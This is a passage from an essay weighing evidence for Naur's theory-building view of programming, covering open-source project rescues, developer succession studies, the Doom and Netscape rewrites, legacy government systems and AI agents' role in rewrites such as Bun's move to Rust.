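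| Why they took over (32 people) | What helped (29 people) | What got in the way (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| They were using the software: 17 | Friendly and active owners or members: 12 | Lack of time: 7 |
| To contribute to open source: 11 | The programming language: 4 | No write access to the main copy: 5 |
| To stop the project from dying: 5 | Good engineering practices: 4 | Having to stay compatible with older versions: 4 |
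| Someone was paying them: 4 | A process for submitting changes for review: 4 | Lack of experience: 3 |

One rescuer had been using the program in his own products and "was struggling with a few bugs", so he "decided to fix them". Anyone can copy a GitHub project and change the copy, but changing the original requires write access from its owners. Getting that access was a problem because several owners had disappeared.

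No category of answers amounts to "I couldn't understand the code", although lack of experience comes close. Documentation isn't among the things that helped either, unless it was counted under good engineering practices. In the 2016 survey about bus factors, developers named documentation more often than anything else as a way to soften the loss of a key person. The questions were different, so I wouldn't make too much of this, but people who have actually taken over a project seem to recall help from colleagues more than help from documentation.

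### Is this evidence against Naur?

Newcomers alone revived around 50 of these 128 programs after the people who understood them had left. On a simple reading of Naur, all 128 should have died at that point. Bennett and Rajlich knew of no program in 2000 that had returned from servicing to evolution. Some of these programs may have done so, but nobody checked whether they had declined as far as servicing.

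But few of them were dead in Naur's sense. He expected a new team to include somebody with at least some knowledge of the old theory, and most of the rescues had one. Even some of the newcomers probably had help. Twelve people credited friendly owners or members, and one of them called the existing maintainer's responsiveness the key factor. So a person who had stopped writing code, or had never written much, could still pass on part of the theory.

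The rescuers also had unusually favorable conditions. The typical surviving program was small, with 54 files when its key developers left. More than half of the rescuers who gave a motive were already users, so they knew what the program was for and what it ought to do. That is a large part of what Naur thought a programmer has to understand. In a library, such a rescuer would be a librarian who can program.

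It is also unclear what survived, because Avelino and colleagues measured survival by authorship. The new key developers had typically worked on about 41% of a program's files. Someone who discarded half of the old code and rewrote it from scratch, as Naur recommended, would meet the test as well as someone who had recovered the original design.

The failed projects are weak evidence for Naur's theory, though, because a program may be left without a maintainer when nobody can understand it or when nobody wants it. Avelino and colleagues cite a survey by Coelho and Valente of the maintainers of 104 failed projects, whose most common explanations were a strong competitor, obsolescence, and the owners' lack of time or interest. The 2019 questionnaire also went only to people who had successfully rescued a project, so its results leave out anyone who worked on the code and then gave up.

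The study is evidence that a small program with many users can often survive its authors' departure, but it falls short of refuting the strong claim. It doesn't estimate how much time or money the rescues took. Its findings are also hard to extend to closed programs, whose users can't read the code and so can't fix a bug, become interested and gradually take over. The owner of a closed program has to find successors and pay them. Money may help, since one rescuer of an open-source project had thought it was at no risk of being abandoned because a company backed it.

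### A larger study with a puzzling title

One of the rescuers thought the whole worry was overblown, since people who need a missing feature in an open-source program will add it themselves or maintain their own copy. The title of Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, seems to promise support for this view. In full, it is *Myth: The loss of core developers is a critical issue for OSS communities*, where OSS stands for open-source software. They repeated the 2019 study on 36,464 projects, most of them much less popular:

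| | 2019 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 of the most popular | 36,464 with at least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
| Lost all key developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Survivors among those | 41% | 27% |
| Rescues by one person | 86% | 96% |
| Survivors' age when the loss happened | Younger than the others | Older than the others |

(GitHub users give a project a star to bookmark it or show that they like it.)

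These numbers make the danger look greater, and Nourry and colleagues themselves call core developers vital to a project's longevity. Nearly three-quarters of the affected projects never found a replacement, so the loss was usually the last important event in the project's life. Nourry and colleagues never explain their title. The best defense of it I can think of is that losing core developers is normal, since nine projects in ten go through it.

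The jump from 16% to 90% comes partly from different definitions of leaving. In the 2019 study, a developer had left only if other people went on committing for at least a year afterwards, so a lone author who finished a program and stopped didn't count if nobody else touched it. Nourry and colleagues appear to count any developer who made no commits for a year, which would include people who had stopped because their programs were finished. They also included many smaller projects, so the two figures don't measure the same risk.

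The two studies also differ on how a project's age affects its chance of being rescued. Avelino and colleagues suggested that older projects attract fewer rescuers because some are already complete. Nourry and colleagues suggested that older projects have had more time to gain users, who may then revive the project for their own purposes. Both could be right, since a very popular project has plenty of potential rescuers from the start, whereas an obscure one may need several years to find any.

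### Recoveries that fade

Neither study establishes how long a rescue lasts. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examined scientific software, such as simulation packages, that had seemed abandoned but later showed new activity. The researchers selected 750 of the more popular projects, because those leave more evidence, and 75 students used the change history, bug reports and other public records to classify what had happened to each.

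Where the students could tell who had done the new work, the original contributors returned 2.7 times as often as new people took over. Only 48 projects were rescues or handoffs, in which a new contributor took charge. Ten of these met the researchers' standard for lasting recovery, which was more than 100 new commits and continuing activity. Another 28 became more active for a while and then declined again.

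The 21% recovery rate for handoffs was a little below the 28% rate for the whole sample, in which most revivals faded. Malviya Thakur and colleagues also found no reliable link between what triggered a revival and whether it lasted. Lasting recoveries tended to follow shorter quiet periods, with a median of three months, compared with six for revivals that faded. A short gap might mean that people still remembered the code, or that the project had never been in much trouble.

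They also give a good reason to distrust any single figure for abandonment. In their larger collection of about 18,000 scientific projects, 18,030 counted as abandoned after one month without a commit, and 8,010 after three years.

### Do departures lead to more faults?

A program can get worse even while people are maintaining it. According to the abstract of Rigby and colleagues' 2016 paper, reproduced by Wilson, earlier research had shown that people who maintain code left by others are less productive and more likely to make mistakes. The evidence that they make more mistakes is rather weak.

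Much of the evidence goes back to a 2010 paper by Audris Mockus about a large software project at Avaya. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reviews its findings. Code was more likely to have customer-reported faults if people had recently left the organization. An influx of newcomers had no such effect, perhaps because they got simple tasks at first. Measures of organizational change explained over 20% of the variation in how prone the code was to faults, although the code's technical complexity mattered more.

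This is what a follower of Naur would expect, but it didn't hold elsewhere. In *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) applied Mockus's model to Google's Chrome browser. After controlling for how many developers shared each part of the code, they found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer faults. They call the result unexpected and note that Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing at the time, while Chrome was growing fast. Departures may do less harm if the team can choose good replacements and isn't demoralized. Less expertise was still associated with more faults in Chrome, so knowledge did matter there.

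Also in 2015, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues studied five well-known open-source projects in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*. For one release of each project, they measured how much code newcomers, leavers and long-term contributors had written in each module. They then counted the faults that developers fixed after the release, reading the fixes by hand because automatic methods of identifying them are unreliable. Modules where newcomers to the project had been active tended to have more fixes for their size, and this pattern was clear in three of the five projects. The activity of people who later left made no visible difference.

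| Software | When people left | When people joined |
|---|---|---|
| Avaya project | More faults | No increase |
| Chrome | Fewer faults | Fewer faults |
| Five open-source projects | No clear link | More faults in three of the five |

The result about newcomers may mean only that busy modules have more faults, because in four of the five projects, modules where long-term contributors had been active also had more fixes. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate the newcomers' effect from other factors but couldn't get usable results.

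Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *Oops!... I did it again*, using four tools for extracting data from change histories. Only one of the four supported the conclusion that newcomers' activity is associated with more faults in most of the projects. The tools' results differed because of apparently trivial details. Two of them missed most of the modules in one project because some of its files lacked the usual Python extension. A finding that depends on that kind of detail is weak evidence for or against Naur.

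Nassif and Robillard measured how much code departing developers left behind but not how many faults it had, so their study doesn't settle the matter. In five of their eight projects, more than half of the abandoned files were still there two years later, and nobody else had worked on them enough to count as knowing them. Such a file may do no harm for years, until someone needs to change it, and a count of faults across a whole project may barely reflect the trouble this causes.

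These studies also count faults, whereas Naur was concerned with whether a change fits the program's design, and a patch that causes no faults may still not fit. The exception for staff fines in the library program, for example, wouldn't add to the fault count.

### How much slower is a successor?

The best evidence on how hard it is to take over someone else's code again comes from Avaya. In *Succession*, Mockus (2009) studied what happens when "developers change, but code stays". He compared 1,012 developers who had taken over code with the people they took it over from. He called the two groups followers and mentors, although a follower and mentor may never have spoken to each other.

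No list of these pairs existed, so Mockus inferred them from the change history. A developer's likely predecessor is someone who worked on many of the same files earlier and made a large share of the changes to them. He tested the method on ten pairs he had identified through interviews. It ranked the true predecessor among the top ten of well over a hundred candidates for seven of the successors, and around twentieth for the other three. Some of the 1,012 pairs are therefore probably wrong.

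For each pair, Mockus divided the successor's changes per month by the predecessor's. He then estimated how this ratio varied with the circumstances. The estimates multiply the ratio that a pair would otherwise have:

| Circumstance | Ratio multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Work moved offshore | 0.53 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| Medium-sized product, compared with the smallest | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
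| Largest products, compared with the smallest | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.42 |

Suppose a predecessor made 20 changes a month, and a successor in the same country on a small product makes 12. The model would predict about six a month if the work had moved offshore, about four if the product had been one of the largest, and about two if both were true. Mockus summed this up by saying that replacing one person takes two people when the work moves offshore, and three on the largest products.

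*Transfer of Code Ownership, Implicit Teams, and Organizational Tomography*, an earlier set of slides by Mockus, gives the plain ratios for a smaller set of pairs. Even successors who worked at the same site as their predecessors made only 24% to 43% as many changes a month as their predecessors did, depending on the site. Successors at a different site made 11% to 29% as many. Some of these averages come from very few people, in one case only six pairs.

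Successors did about half as well when the code they inherited had been a sideline for their predecessor, which makes sense if people have a less complete theory of code that isn't their main job. Successors also did worse when they shared a predecessor. If four people inherited from the same person, each had about half the ratio of someone who had a predecessor to himself. Naur, who thought newcomers have to work closely with someone who has the theory, could say that each of the four got less attention. A more mundane explanation is that the four divided up one person's work. The date of the transfer made no detectable difference, so the company didn't seem to get better at handovers with practice.

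### What a count of changes misses

All of these ratios use the change as the unit of work, which is convenient because every change leaves a record. But a one-line fix for a fault that took a week to track down counts the same as a spelling correction. The count also leaves out time spent reviewing other people's code, talking to customers and answering a successor's questions.

This could make successors look worse than they are. The predecessor may have worked on the program when it was new and had many easy features to add, while the successor had to fix obscure faults in old code. Mockus's way of matching pairs adds to the problem because it favors predecessors who made a great many changes, and almost anyone would seem slow by comparison. Both problems affect the plain ratios more than the comparison between offshore and other successors. They may well affect the figure for the largest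 products, which probably changed most between the predecessor's time and the successor's.

Counting changes can also make people who don't understand the program look more productive than those who do. In the library program, someone who writes exceptions and then has to find where they conflict may record several changes, while a colleague who uses the table records one for the same work.

*Developer Fluency* (Minghui Zhou and Mockus, 2010) studied part of this problem by following developers as they settled into projects. On three small and medium-sized projects, the number of tasks a developer completed each month rose at first and leveled off within a few months. On a large project, this took up to a year. But when Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept rising for all three years they measured. The tasks also became more important to the project over time.

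So a manager who counts finished tasks might conclude after six months that a new developer knows the program, when the developer has only become quick at the easy parts. This also fits Aranda's suggestion about why newcomers at Avaya didn't cause more faults. Some of the later improvement may be general skill, or familiarity with the company and its customers, which a developer would take to the next program. The improvement still seems the best available guide to how long it takes to build something like Naur's theory on a large system, but the measurements stopped at three years, so it may take longer.

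### Successors who were not strangers

This work supports Naur's weak claim. Taking over code is slow, especially for large programs, and the last part of the learning takes years. The figures are harder to apply to a team of outsiders. Avaya's successors joined a company that still owned the program, sold it, and talked to its customers. They had the same tools and test equipment as their predecessors, and often someone who remembered the design still worked there, even if the successor never met them. A team with only the files would have none of this, so I expect it would be slower than these figures suggest, at least at the start.

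An outside team might not be slower in every respect. Some of the offshore penalty presumably came from time zones, language and less experienced staff, and a team of experts in one room wouldn't have those problems. Outsiders also don't have to keep existing customers happy while they learn, as a company's own successors do. If they want the program for only one purpose, they can ignore most of its features, and may never need to understand the parts that took Avaya's developers three years to learn.

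## Can a program be revived from its text, or is rewriting cheaper?

Naur thought that a new team should usually discard a dead program's text and start afresh, which would cost no more than reviving it. The best-known cases don't clearly support him. Strangers have maintained and extended one old game for more than 25 years, while Netscape lost much of its market during a rewrite of its web browser. But neither program was quite dead in Naur's sense, so these cases don't test his advice directly.

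If a new team only wants to run the program, it needs a suitable machine and working copies of the other software the program relies on. The team can often run the program without knowing why any of the code is written the way it is.

### How a team tries to revive a program

To change a program safely, a new team usually starts with design recovery, also called reverse engineering, which means working back from the code to a description of the program's parts and how they depend on each other. Tools can help by listing which functions call which others and where each piece of data goes. In the wholesaler's program, a tool might show that the invoices and the online shop use the same function for delivery charges, so a new fee for the islands would affect both. But it couldn't show why the owner chose a flat fee.

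By 2000, according to Bennett and Rajlich, these techniques had helped people understand programs, but nobody had had much success extracting a high-level design and building a new system from it. The work took highly skilled engineers and business experts a lot of time, and some of the rules they recovered might be out of date. The old system could also be the only remaining record of an organization's rules, in which case a team that discards the program text, as Naur advised, loses its best description of the problem.

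Programmers can also trace a program, which means recording which lines run and what values they produce. A month of traces would show which parts of the delivery code customers trigger, but would miss anything that happens only at the end of the year.

Before changing anything, a careful team records what the program does now in characterization tests. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, demonstrates them on a short function that seems to strip tags from text (markers such as `<b>` and `</b>`, which make the words between them bold). The programmer writes a test with a deliberately wrong answer, runs it, and reads in the failure message what the function really produced. She copies that result into the test and moves on to another input. The first two results below are Feathers's own, and the others follow from his code:

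| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| `plain text` | `plain text` |
| `<>` | nothing |
| `<em>now</em> or never` | `now or never` |
| `<b>now</b> or never` | `nowor never` |
| `5 < 6` | `5` |

The function loses a space in the fourth case because it always skips four characters, starting at the slash, which is right only for tags with two-letter names. The author may have miscounted, or the function may have only handled texts with two-letter tags, which would make the shortcut sensible. The tests, design recovery and tracing wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the reason isn't in the code or its behavior.

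Feathers recommends keeping such a test until someone establishes that the behavior is a fault. Early in his career he fixed what he had been told was a bug, and users complained because they relied on the old behavior.

### Strangers revive Doom

On December 23, 1997, id Software released the source code of its 1993 shooting game Doom. Bernd Kreimeier, an outsider who had hoped to write a book about the code, had tidied it up first. The released version ran only on Linux because the original DOS version used another company's sound software. According to *Doom source code*, a page on the fan-run Doom Wiki, a version intended to bring the game back to DOS came out the same day.

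A team of at least half a dozen programmers built a version called Boom, which removed many of the game's built-in limits, fixed old faults and gave level designers dozens of new features. TeamTNT's *TNT BOOM Phase I Source Release* (1998) is dated May 27, five months after id's release. These changes to the program's abilities went well beyond the patches that Bennett and Rajlich would call servicing.

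This is good evidence against the strong claim, but the team had more than the published text. Haley recounts in *A Slightly Condensed Genealogy of DOOM Source Ports* that Doom's lead programmer, John Carmack, had given them temporary access to the original DOS code, though this emerged years later. They needed that code partly because Kreimeier's tidying and the earlier move to Linux had introduced problems.

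Carmack had also explained some of the reasoning behind the code. Doom stores each level in a BSP tree, which divides space into smaller and smaller regions and helps the game draw walls efficiently. It uses separate, messier code to check whether one character can see another. In his release note, which *osgcc/DOOM* reproduces, Carmack explained that he hadn't realized the tree would work for both. He suggested replacing the messy code and said which part would be easy. Without the note, a stranger might suspect a good reason for the separate code and leave it alone.

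A later version, Chocolate Doom, has the opposite aim to Boom's. Its developers want to preserve the original game exactly, including its bugs. They can check this because players had been recording their games for years. A Doom recording stores the player's commands, and the game carries them out again during playback, so a small difference in the program's behavior can send the recorded player off course. *Statistics driver*, another Doom Wiki page, describes a tool that plays a large archive of these recordings in both the original game and Chocolate Doom and compares the results at the end of each level. The thousands of recordings are in effect characterization tests, although the players didn't make them for that purpose.

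Even that many tests leave gaps. olafurw (2022) set up similar tests to run after every proposed change to another copy of the code. Ordinary games weren't enough, so olafurw asked speedrunners (people who compete to finish games quickly) for recordings of strange behavior.

The developers of ZDoom, by contrast, gave up compatibility with the original recordings, according to the ZDoom Wiki. Naur predicted that a revived theory would differ from the original authors' theory. The difference did not harm players who wanted a more flexible game, but it would matter a great deal in a program that calculates pensions.

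### Why Doom was an easy case

Doom was small enough for one person to tidy up, and its file names show its structure. Files that begin with R deal with drawing, P with the game's rules, and S with sound. Anyone who owned the game could check how it should behave. The release came with some documentation and Carmack's comments, and people could reach him afterwards. Doom had all these advantages at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

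When Netscape released the code of its web browser in March 1998, under the name Mozilla, outsiders found it hard to work on. Hecker (1999), writing from inside the project, lists the reasons in *Mozilla at One*. The code was large and complex, and the release was incomplete. People who had never worked at Netscape struggled to build a running program from it. There was little introductory documentation, and much of it was out of date.

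After a year, the contributors were about a hundred full-time Netscape employees and thirty part-time outsiders, according to project leader Jamie Zawinski's resignation letter, quoted in The Register (1999). The outsiders had begun adapting the browser to other operating systems, and some versions, such as the one for OS/2, were well along. They had also contributed self-contained parts, such as a component for reading data files. These jobs probably required less understanding of the whole design than changing how the browser laid out pages. Hecker also mentions obstacles unrelated to understanding, including the license and a widespread belief that Netscape didn't want help.

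### Netscape's rewrite

Netscape's own developers had meanwhile decided to replace the part of the browser that arranges text and pictures on the page. Some of the old code dated back to Netscape 1.0. They had planned to release version 5 with the old code, but many web developers were demanding full support for the current web standards, which it was far from providing. Hecker writes that Netscape's developers expected a delay of at least a few months, especially since many other parts of the browser would have to be rewritten to fit the new code.

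The rewrite took much longer. Eric Raymond, an open-source advocate, noted in *Epilog* (2000) that the Mozilla project still hadn't shipped a production-quality browser two and a half years after its launch (a period that includes the months before the decision to rewrite). By then Netscape had lost much of its market to Microsoft.

In his essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. He argued that programmers think old code is a mess mainly because "It's harder to read code than to write it." In his example, a function that opens a window has grown to two pages, and nobody knows why. The extra lines are bug fixes. One handles a user removing a floppy disk halfway through, and another handles a computer that is short of memory. Each bug took weeks of real use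 to find, even if the fix was only a couple of characters. A team that starts again will have to find these bugs again, and it probably won't be the team that wrote the first version.

Doom's later history supports him on this point. In *MBF Code Notes*, Phipps advises anyone starting a new version to build on a recent community version, because starting from id's original code means repeating years of bug fixes.

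Naur and Spolsky agree that reading other people's code is hard, but they disagree about whether code that nobody understands is worth keeping. Naur considers it a burden on the new team. Spolsky would keep it because its fixes go on working even if nobody remembers the reasons for them. He is right about running the program, but a programmer who has to change his example of a two-page function may well delete an odd line if she doesn't know that it fixes a floppy disk bug.

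Netscape's rewrite is weaker evidence against Naur than it first appears, because he recommended rewriting programs whose teams had dissolved, and Netscape still employed about a hundred developers. We also don't know how Netscape would have done with a different plan. Hecker thought it impossible to say whether releasing the old version first would have been faster overall, and Spolsky gives no figures for the alternative. The rewrite eventually produced a browser that people wanted. Mozilla co-founder Brendan Eich later wrote that version 1.0, released in 2002, "didn't suck". A larger company might have coped better with the wait.

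### Estimating the break-even point

COCOMO II, a model for estimating the cost of software projects, gives a rough idea of when changing old code costs more than writing new code. The USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) published the formula in the model's manual. In slightly simplified form, with everything as a percentage, it is:

```
A = 0.4 × design changed + 0.3 × code changed + 0.3 × integration work

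cost = 8 + A × (1 + 0.02 × S × U)    if A is 50 or less
cost = 8 + A + S × U                 if A is more than 50
```

- **A** is the overall amount of change. Integration work means fitting the code into the finished product and testing it, compared with the usual effort for a program of that size.
- **S** is the penalty for having to understand the code, from 10 for clear, well-documented code to 50 for a tangle.
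- **U** is the programmer's unfamiliarity with the code, from 0 for someone who works with it every day to 1 for a stranger.
- **8** is the model's highest allowance for assessing the old code beforehand.

A result of 100 means that adapting the old code takes as much effort as writing the same amount from scratch. Suppose a team has to change 20% of a program's design and 30% of its code, and do half the usual integration work. A is then 8 + 9 + 15 = 32. People who know the program need 40% of the effort of a rewrite. People who don't know it, and find the code tangled, need 72%, which is nearly twice as much but still less than starting again.

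Setting the cost to 100 gives the amount of change at which a rewrite becomes the better choice:

| Who changes the code | Break-even value of A |
|---|---|
| Someone who works with it every day | 92 |
| A stranger, if the code is clear | 82 |
| A stranger, if the code is average | 62 |
| A stranger, if the code is a tangle | 46 |

On these figures, Naur's advice to rewrite is right for tangled programs that need extensive changes, but wrong for most others. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Goedecke similarly says that Naur overstated the case for rewriting, at least for large programs.

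The model draws partly on a study of nearly 3,000 reused modules at NASA, in which even small changes were disproportionately expensive, but some of the model's ratings are subjective. It also covers only development effort, not the years of use in which people discover a new program's faults, which are Spolsky's main concern.

Automatic translation into another language can take much less work than either option. The manual describes a project in which tools translated 80% of the code, about 13,000 statements in the old business language COBOL. The project took 35 person-months, while the ordinary formula would have predicted 152. Translation can get a program onto a modern machine, but it doesn't help anyone understand the program's rules better.

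### Government systems that are hard to replace

Many organizations keep running their old programs without reviving or rewriting them. In *Information Technology* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 69 old federal systems and identified the 11 most in need of modernization, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Treasury's two systems, aged 51 and 59, are written in COBOL and assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and fewer and fewer people have the skills to maintain them.

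Replacing such systems is slow. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten systems on a similar list GAO drew up in 2019. One of the others still had no planned completion date. Of the 11 systems on the newer list, only three had modernization plans that included milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. Two, including the 60-year-old one at the Department of Defense, had no plan.

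These systems are hard to replace, but GAO didn't measure how well anyone understands them. A shortage of COBOL programmers isn't the same as a lost theory, because a good programmer can learn COBOL much faster than fifty years of exceptions to the tax rules. And someone on the staff may know those exceptions well without being able to read COBOL. Money and management also affect how quickly agencies replace these systems, so the slow progress is only indirect evidence that lost understanding makes old programs expensive to replace.

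Leaving a program alone isn't always safe either. The Environmental Protection Agency's system runs on obsolete hardware with security weaknesses that nobody can fix without modernizing the system. An owner in this position has to act even if the program's users are happy with it.

### When each choice is cheapest

Suppose a company inherits a program from a team that has left. It could patch the program whenever necessary without trying to understand the whole design, revive it properly, or rewrite it. The costs, in person-months, might look like this:

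| | Before the first change | For each change |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 4 |
| Revive | 12 | 2 |
| Rewrite | 40 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, patching is cheapest for fewer than six changes, revival for six to 28, and a rewrite for more than that. If the company needs no changes and the machine is sound, it should leave the program alone. The exact thresholds don't matter, but the order probably holds quite widely, because money spent on understanding a program is recovered only if people go on changing it. Patching also gets more expensive as exceptions accumulate, which would make revival worthwhile sooner.

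How much work a rewrite takes depends heavily on whether the problem has been stated outside the program. For a compiler, the programming language's definition usually sets out the task, so a new team can write another compiler and check it against that definition. This may be why rewriting seemed attractive to Naur, who had written compilers himself. If a benefits system's rules exist only in its code, a new team would have to do most of the work of reviving the program before it could start the rewrite. Coding agents can greatly reduce the work of writing code, but this helps less when the main difficulty is finding out what to write.

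Owners rarely know in advance how many changes they will need, so they may not want to commit to a full revival. Bennett and Rajlich suggest reviving the program gradually, with programmers writing down what they have learned about the code after each change. The parts that change most often would then slowly become well documented. Spolsky's alternative to rewriting is also gradual. On one project, he and his colleagues spent several months rearranging the code without discarding any that worked.

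A company that rewrites a program still needs the old one in the meantime. Microsoft once tried to rewrite Word from scratch and gave up. Spolsky points out that the company had kept working on the old version throughout, so it still had a product to sell.

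## Can an AI model acquire the theory of a program?

Coding agents have made it much easier to write code. They would help far more with reviving old programs if they could also work out why the code is the way it is. Programmers disagree about whether they can, because they disagree about what counts as having a theory and about how well agents do without help from anyone who knows the program.

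### The residue of other people's theories

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, argues that language models can't have a theory in Ryle's sense because they learn from text. Text is what people leave behind after building a theory, so on this view a model has studied the results of theory building but has never done it. Dave grants that a model may seem to explain a program and answer questions about it, but he calls this an illusion. Jørgensen, in *Programming as Theory Building (and What 2026 Might Demand)*, also denies that agents build such theories, and thinks that people who describe them as thinking or knowing are projecting.

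Ryle's account is hard to use as an argument that a model can't have the theory of a program. For him, having a theory meant being prepared to tell it or apply it, and much of his book argues against looking for a hidden inner process behind intelligent behavior. An agent that could explain a program, defend its design and change it well in a wide range of cases would seem to meet his definition. Dave accepts that if models ever replaced programmers, either they would have theories by Ryle's definition or Naur would be wrong about programming. So he too counts performance as evidence, but he doesn't expect models to perform that well.

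Goedecke has some sympathy for the idea that only minds can have theories, but he thinks the distinction makes no practical difference. If he can watch a model test hypotheses about a system and answer questions about it correctly, he doesn't care whether the model has a real theory or a "synthetic equivalent".

A few good answers don't show that a model has the theory of a program, though. A model that has seen thousands of lending programs may be right about the one in our library only because most libraries work alike. Goedecke allows that agents may be matching a program to similar ones in their training data, or forming local theories that are good enough as long as nobody builds too many of them on top of each other. A fair test would therefore include questions about what makes a program unusual.

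Dave's argument also leaves out what happens after training. An agent usually first sees a particular program when someone assigns it work there. Its training is more like a programmer's education, and its work on the program then looks a lot like digging. Goedecke points out that agents' logs are full of guesses about how a system works, attempts to confirm or refute them, and revised guesses. He often races agents to find the cause of a bug, and they sometimes find it first.

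Naur's claim that nobody can state criteria for resemblance doesn't rule this out either. It would be a serious problem for a machine that worked from hand-written rules, but a trained model doesn't need stated criteria.

### Starting again every session

Burke describes a more practical difficulty, which is that an ordinary working session doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Whatever an agent finds out about a program during the session exists only in its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. If Naur is right that a program's theory exists mainly in people's heads, Burke writes, the programmer has to hold all of it, because the model can't learn it. Burke's own system follows Knuth's view that prose can convey a theory, which would let an agent read the theory again each session. Goedecke thinks agents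 do build at least partial theories, but have to start from scratch each session, so they are always in the position of a new team facing a dead program.

Suppose that on Monday Ana tells an agent that the library's card types have to match the council's bylaw. The agent leaves the table of card types alone and exempts staff from fines elsewhere in the code. On Thursday Ben starts a new session and asks for longer loans for volunteers. This agent sees the table and reasonably adds a row called "Volunteer", so the table no longer matches the bylaw. If Ben asks why the staff exemption isn't in the table too, the agent can only infer a reason from the code, and that reason may sound convincing but be wrong.

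One sentence about the bylaw in a file would have prevented this. Many projects now keep a file of instructions, often named AGENTS.md, that agents read at the start of each session. But these files have much the same problems as documentation for people. OpenAI's *harness engineering*, an account of building software with the company's agent Codex, reports that putting everything into one big file failed. The team concluded that an agent needs "a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual", and made the project's own files the authoritative record of what the team knew. Parnas and Clements made a similar complaint about documentation forty years earlier.

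A longer context window lets an agent read more of a program at once and lets a session last longer. OpenAI's team regularly saw Codex work on one task for more than six hours. Goedecke hopes for sessions long enough to hold weeks of changes, or for agents that can store what they learn in their own weights. But Jackson and Meng (2026), in the MIT slides *challenges of AI-based software development*, recommend giving a model exactly the context that a task needs. They cite an estimate by the company Morph that poor control of context wastes up to 80% of the text agents process.

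Notes seem to help. In the PRAXIS experiments, agents with notes from earlier practice on the same project did much better on new tasks, though they still failed most of them.

### Who supplied the theory?

When an agent succeeds, the theory may have come from somebody else. Jackson and Meng give the older example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports and their fixes from 12 projects, which was for a while the standard test of coding models. In 2025, researchers at York University found that in 33% of the successful fixes, the problem report given to the model had contained the solution. Another 31% counted as correct only because the tests were incomplete. Nearly all of the reports also predated the model's training cutoff. After allowing for these problems, the researchers put GPT-4's success rate at 0.55%.

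GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the figure doesn't show what agents can do now. But the same question applies to the much more impressive results of 2026.

### Bun's move to Rust

Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and small mistakes in memory management kept causing crashes. In May 2026 he had up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed a year.

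Sumner supplied much of the theory. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Bun's Zig code should be written in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. He read the output for most of the 11 days, and when he found a mistake, he usually changed the instructions that caused it instead of correcting the code.

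Sumner wanted a mechanical translation, so the agents took Bun's design from the old code and could carry over the reasons behind it without understanding them. A comment in the Zig code explains why the program treats a certain kind of name clash as harmless: "Presumably this is because the imports may be type-only". The Rust version repeats the comment, including the word "presumably".

Bun's tests were the standard of correctness. They were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and they made over a million checks. The agents' code had to pass every test, and Sumner made sure that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

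The agents did recover one part of the theory themselves. For every piece of data that Bun keeps in memory, someone has to know when the program has finished with it. The Zig code didn't state this in any one place, and the team had relied partly on paying close attention. Agents traced how the program used each item and proposed an answer, and two more agents looked for faults in each proposal. The results went into a table that all the agents used. Experienced programmers carry this knowledge in their heads, but the agents could get it from the program text because it depends on what the code does, not on what anyone intended.

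Sumner reports 19 faults that the translation introduced. In one, an agent had used 64 as a placeholder for a larger value and left a comment about replacing it later. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Most of the other faults came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest. But the new version works. Anthropic has shipped it inside its coding tool since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his copy of the tool.

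The case doesn't contradict Naur much, because the program was alive throughout. It weakens Spolsky's warning about rewrites, because a line-by-line translation keeps the odd-looking fixes that a team starting afresh would lose, and agents have reduced the work enough for one person to attempt it.

### GitHub's rewrite and the factoring records

GitHub similarly used Copilot, its coding agent, to rewrite the software that runs Copilot. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) reports that the new version has 800,000 lines of Rust and says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub replaced the old code piece by piece in 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review, while continuing to release new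 versions.

Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The engineer also had a team supporting him, and everyone who understood the old software worked for the same company. So we can learn even less from this case than from Bun about what agents can do with a program whose authors have gone.

The same caution applies to hopes of modernizing the world's legacy code with AI. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a multi-million-line codebase in months. Sumner has since beaten the advertised pace with Bun, but he was its author and had a thorough set of tests, whereas a fifty-year-old tax system may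 have no original authors available and no thorough tests.

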